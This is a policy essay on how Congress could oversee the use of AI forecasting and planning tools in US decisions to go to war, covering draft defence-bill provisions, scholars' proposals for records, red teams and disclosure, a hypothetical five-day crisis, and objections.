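The provision would mainly address over-optimism, because somebody would have to test a planning tool and auditors could trace how it produced a forecast. It would do little to protect time for debate, because the bill calls for "operationally responsive" requirements and fast approval of updated models, and the Pentagon could keep using its current systems while it wrote the policies. The provision would not bring anyone new into the decision. Congress would learn that Central Command was allowed to plan campaigns with a certain model, but would not see the model's forecasts, such as a 40% chance that the next war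 would last six months.

A determined administration could get around it in several ways. The defence secretary would write the standards and could make them easy to meet. They would bind only the Pentagon, so the White House could use its own chatbot or a CIA tool. Lawyers could also argue that the decision to start a war is political rather than operational.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version in June by 18 votes to 9. It would write the directive's standard of human judgement into law, so that a president could not remove it by memorandum, and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and collect reports of failures and near misses. But these rules are about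 weapons and targets, so a forecast of a quick victory would still go largely unexamined. The Arms Control Association notes that the administration wants to cut the budget of the office that would test the systems by two-thirds, which could leave too little money for the tests the law would require.

By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put such limits into the final act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress had not enacted it by early December, so the rule on planning tools had no legal force. A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of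 Representatives, 2026), was still awaiting introduction on 8 December. Provisions from one chamber's version often change or disappear before a bill becomes law.

An existing law comes closer to covering the forecasts that presidents hear. The 2026 defence act requires heads of intelligence agencies to track their AI's performance, including its efficacy and trustworthiness, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its models, as LawAI explains. These rules could expose a tool that is regularly overconfident about missile numbers or troop movements. However, the agencies evaluate their own tools, and good scores on such questions would be little evidence that a tool can predict whether a foreign government will collapse.

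### What scholars propose

Ashley Deeks gave congressional staff a list of options at a December 2023 session summarised by Brookings. Congress could require officials to notify the president when they use a high-risk AI tool, and require the president to approve or reject its use. It could also stop the president and defence secretary from delegating their authority over military AI, ban particular uses, or create an independent oversight board.

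Notifying the president that AI had contributed to a briefing would have helped if Claude contributed to Trump's briefings on Iran, since he may not have known where the numbers came from. Notification would make an undecided president more careful. A president who already wants the war could sign the form and go ahead with it, though his signature would make it harder to blame the software afterwards.

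The law on covert action is a more promising model for the external check, and Deeks has written about applying it to national security AI. The president must approve each covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only the Gang of Eight. Under a similar law for AI used in war planning, the president could therefore end up informing only the same eight people Rubio briefed before the attack on Iran.

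Deeks suggested modelling the oversight board on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Such a board would add people whose job is to question the software. But in January 2025 Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Deeks also warned that the executive branch would resist a law requiring human participation in decisions to use AI-enabled weapons, because the president is commander in chief. She thought Congress's control of funding was its strongest power.

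The Australian National University project that Erskine led sent the UN secretary-general non-binding recommendations, some of them specific. Mitja Sienknecht, a political scientist, proposes a government AI department to advise everyone involved in a decision to use force. Its staff would include lawyers, ethicists, engineers, members of civil society and the integrators who fit software into an organisation. Sienknecht wants the department to ensure that identifiable people bear responsibility for a war, because software can't.

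The department would put people who understand the software back into the discussion. But it would only advise, and a president could exclude it, as Trump excluded even his treasury and energy secretaries from the final meeting on Iran. It could also give a leader someone else to blame. Congress could make the department harder to ignore by forbidding government lawyers to rely on an AI forecast unless the department had reviewed it in writing.

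Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo would put more effort into training analysts, which he thinks governments neglect in favour of improving models. He recommends teaching analysts to think through several possible futures. He would also add a "challenge function" to Australia's strategic assessment work, with staff who question AI-supported intelligence. He wants agencies to practise this before a crisis. These measures would address over-optimism and groups' tendency to settle on one view. Even Friedman's two-minute training reduced officials' overconfidence a little. But training analysts cannot help if the leader consults a model without them.

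Two other proposals concern time and expertise. Neil Renic suggests virtual-reality exercises in which officials make the same decision under different amounts of time pressure, to find when they can no longer question the system. A government could use the results to set a minimum review period. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, would ban automated decisions to go to war and make experts in intelligence and military affairs central to the decision, because technicians alone cannot judge what an output means. However, leaders could meet the requirement for experts by choosing ones who already agree with them.

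### Records, critics and disclosure

A useful record of AI advice would contain the model's version, the data and instructions staff gave it, and every run, including those they never showed the leader. Staff who reran a simulation until they liked the answer would leave the rejected answers in the file. The record would discourage over-optimism before a war only if staff expected someone else to read it. They could deposit a daily copy with the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. An inspector general would be a weaker choice, because a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025. Officials could also avoid the system. In March 2025, Hegseth, Vance and others discussed imminent strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat in which some messages were set to disappear.

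Congress could also require a separate team to argue against any plan to start a war. The team should use a different model, since copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in the project led by Erskine, suggest that such a team could also use AI to help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear, and how their own actions may have caused that fear.

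A permanent critic can become easy to ignore. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after failing to foresee the 1973 war, but Hamas's 2023 attack still surprised it. Trump heard serious objections before attacking Iran and mostly didn't answer them. A stronger rule would make the president reply in writing to the main objection before giving the order. He could still dismiss it in one sentence, but Congress and later investigators would have a record of his reply.

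The third design is disclosure of forecasts. The War Powers Resolution requires an estimate of scope and duration only after a president has sent in forces, and Trump's report on Iran gave no estimate. Congress could demand the full range of forecasts before an attack and require officials to give the same forecasts to government lawyers. An administration could then no longer tell its lawyers that a war would be short while ordering supplies for 120 days. It might respond by making no forecast, so the law would have to treat an operation without one as a long war that needs a vote.

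One way Congress can enforce such duties is to restrict officials' travel. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes provisions in the Senate bill that would limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The previous year's act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited video of the boat strikes. Such limits may speed up a late report, but they're unlikely to stop a president who plans to attack within days.

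Legislators would also need people who could check what they received. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 so that it would not have to depend on the president's figures. A similar office could have security-cleared analysts and its own AI models. The administration could withhold classified data, but the office could still do useful work with public information. The memo that Claude wrote for Alex de Waal used no classified information and predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

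### A five-day crisis

Suppose that on Monday satellites show a hostile state moving missiles towards a shipping strait, and the president wants to bomb them on Friday night. Software drafts the plan on Monday. Planners then simulate the war 20 times. The fighting ends within a week in 15 runs and lasts more than 60 days in the other 5. Current rules would let an official tell the lawyers and the Gang of Eight that the war would most likely last less than a week, without mentioning the 5 longer runs.

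The table shows what would happen with all four designs in force. The figures are invented.

| Day | What the rules require | How the president could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Staff record all 20 runs and deposit a copy outside the executive | Consult a chatbot on a private phone |
| Tuesday | A separate team argues against the attack. It assumes the enemy's allies join in, and 11 of its 20 runs last more than 60 days | Give the team weak staff or little access |
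| Wednesday | Lawyers and the relevant committees receive both sets of runs, without the targets or date | Attack on Tuesday night |
| Thursday | Congress's analysts test the assumptions, and members question the planners | Withhold classified data |
| Friday | The president answers the main objection in writing, and Congress can vote | Give a token answer and attack without a vote |

The attack could still begin on Friday night, but the rules give critics the time that AI saved by cutting the planning from days to hours. They also give Congress a specific question to discuss, whether the enemy's allies would fight. The chance of a long war is 25% in one set of runs and 55% in the other, depending on the answer. Members can question a diplomat about this without understanding the model.

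The president could most easily avoid the rule by attacking before Wednesday. A law could allow this only when an enemy attack was under way or about to begin, and require him to hand over the complete file within a day. He would decide for himself, at least at first, whether the exception applied, but the file would show whether any person or software had warned of an imminent attack.

### Objections

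Delay can lead to deaths when a country is under attack. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to Erskine's project, imagines a state whose AI safeguards slow its decisions so much that an adversary no longer fears its response. This is a good reason to exempt missile defence and immediate retaliation, but a weaker reason to exempt a war of choice, where the attacker sets the date. The hardest case falls between these, when an ally is under attack and the president wants to join the war. A five-day wait might be too long for the ally, although Congress can act faster, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor.

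Leaks are a more general problem. If each person who knows of a plan has a 1% chance of revealing it, telling eight members of Congress creates about an 8% chance of a leak, and telling 60 creates about a 45% chance. But if 500 officials and officers already know, a leak is almost certain even if no legislator is told. The real risk varies from person to person, and opponents of the war have more reason to talk. Congress can reduce the damage from a leak by asking for forecasts without targets or dates, as in the example.

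Others worry that rivals will move faster. Deeks told the congressional staff that the widespread belief in a Cold War-style competition with China could slow or prevent regulation. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. Some rules would cause little delay. Software can save its runs automatically, and a critic can work while ships and aircraft move into position. Waiting for Congress's approval is a greater disadvantage, especially if the enemy can hide its missiles in the meantime.

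The most serious objection is that legislatures lack political will rather than information. In September 2002 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that fighting Iraq would cost $6–9 billion a month, but gave no total because nobody knew how long the war would last. Congress authorised the war the next month. By November 2026 senators had seen how the war with Iran was going and still refused to limit it. A better forecast would probably not have changed many of those votes.

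Disclosure might have changed one or two votes, which can matter, since the September resolution failed by one. But a president can veto a binding resolution, and Trump resumed bombing after both houses passed the non-binding one in June. Disclosure would therefore have more effect if the law also changed what happens when Congress does nothing. In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed cutting off money for hostilities after 20 days unless Congress authorised them. The war would then end if members avoided a difficult vote, and the president would have to persuade them that his forecasts were sound. To become law, the proposal would need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
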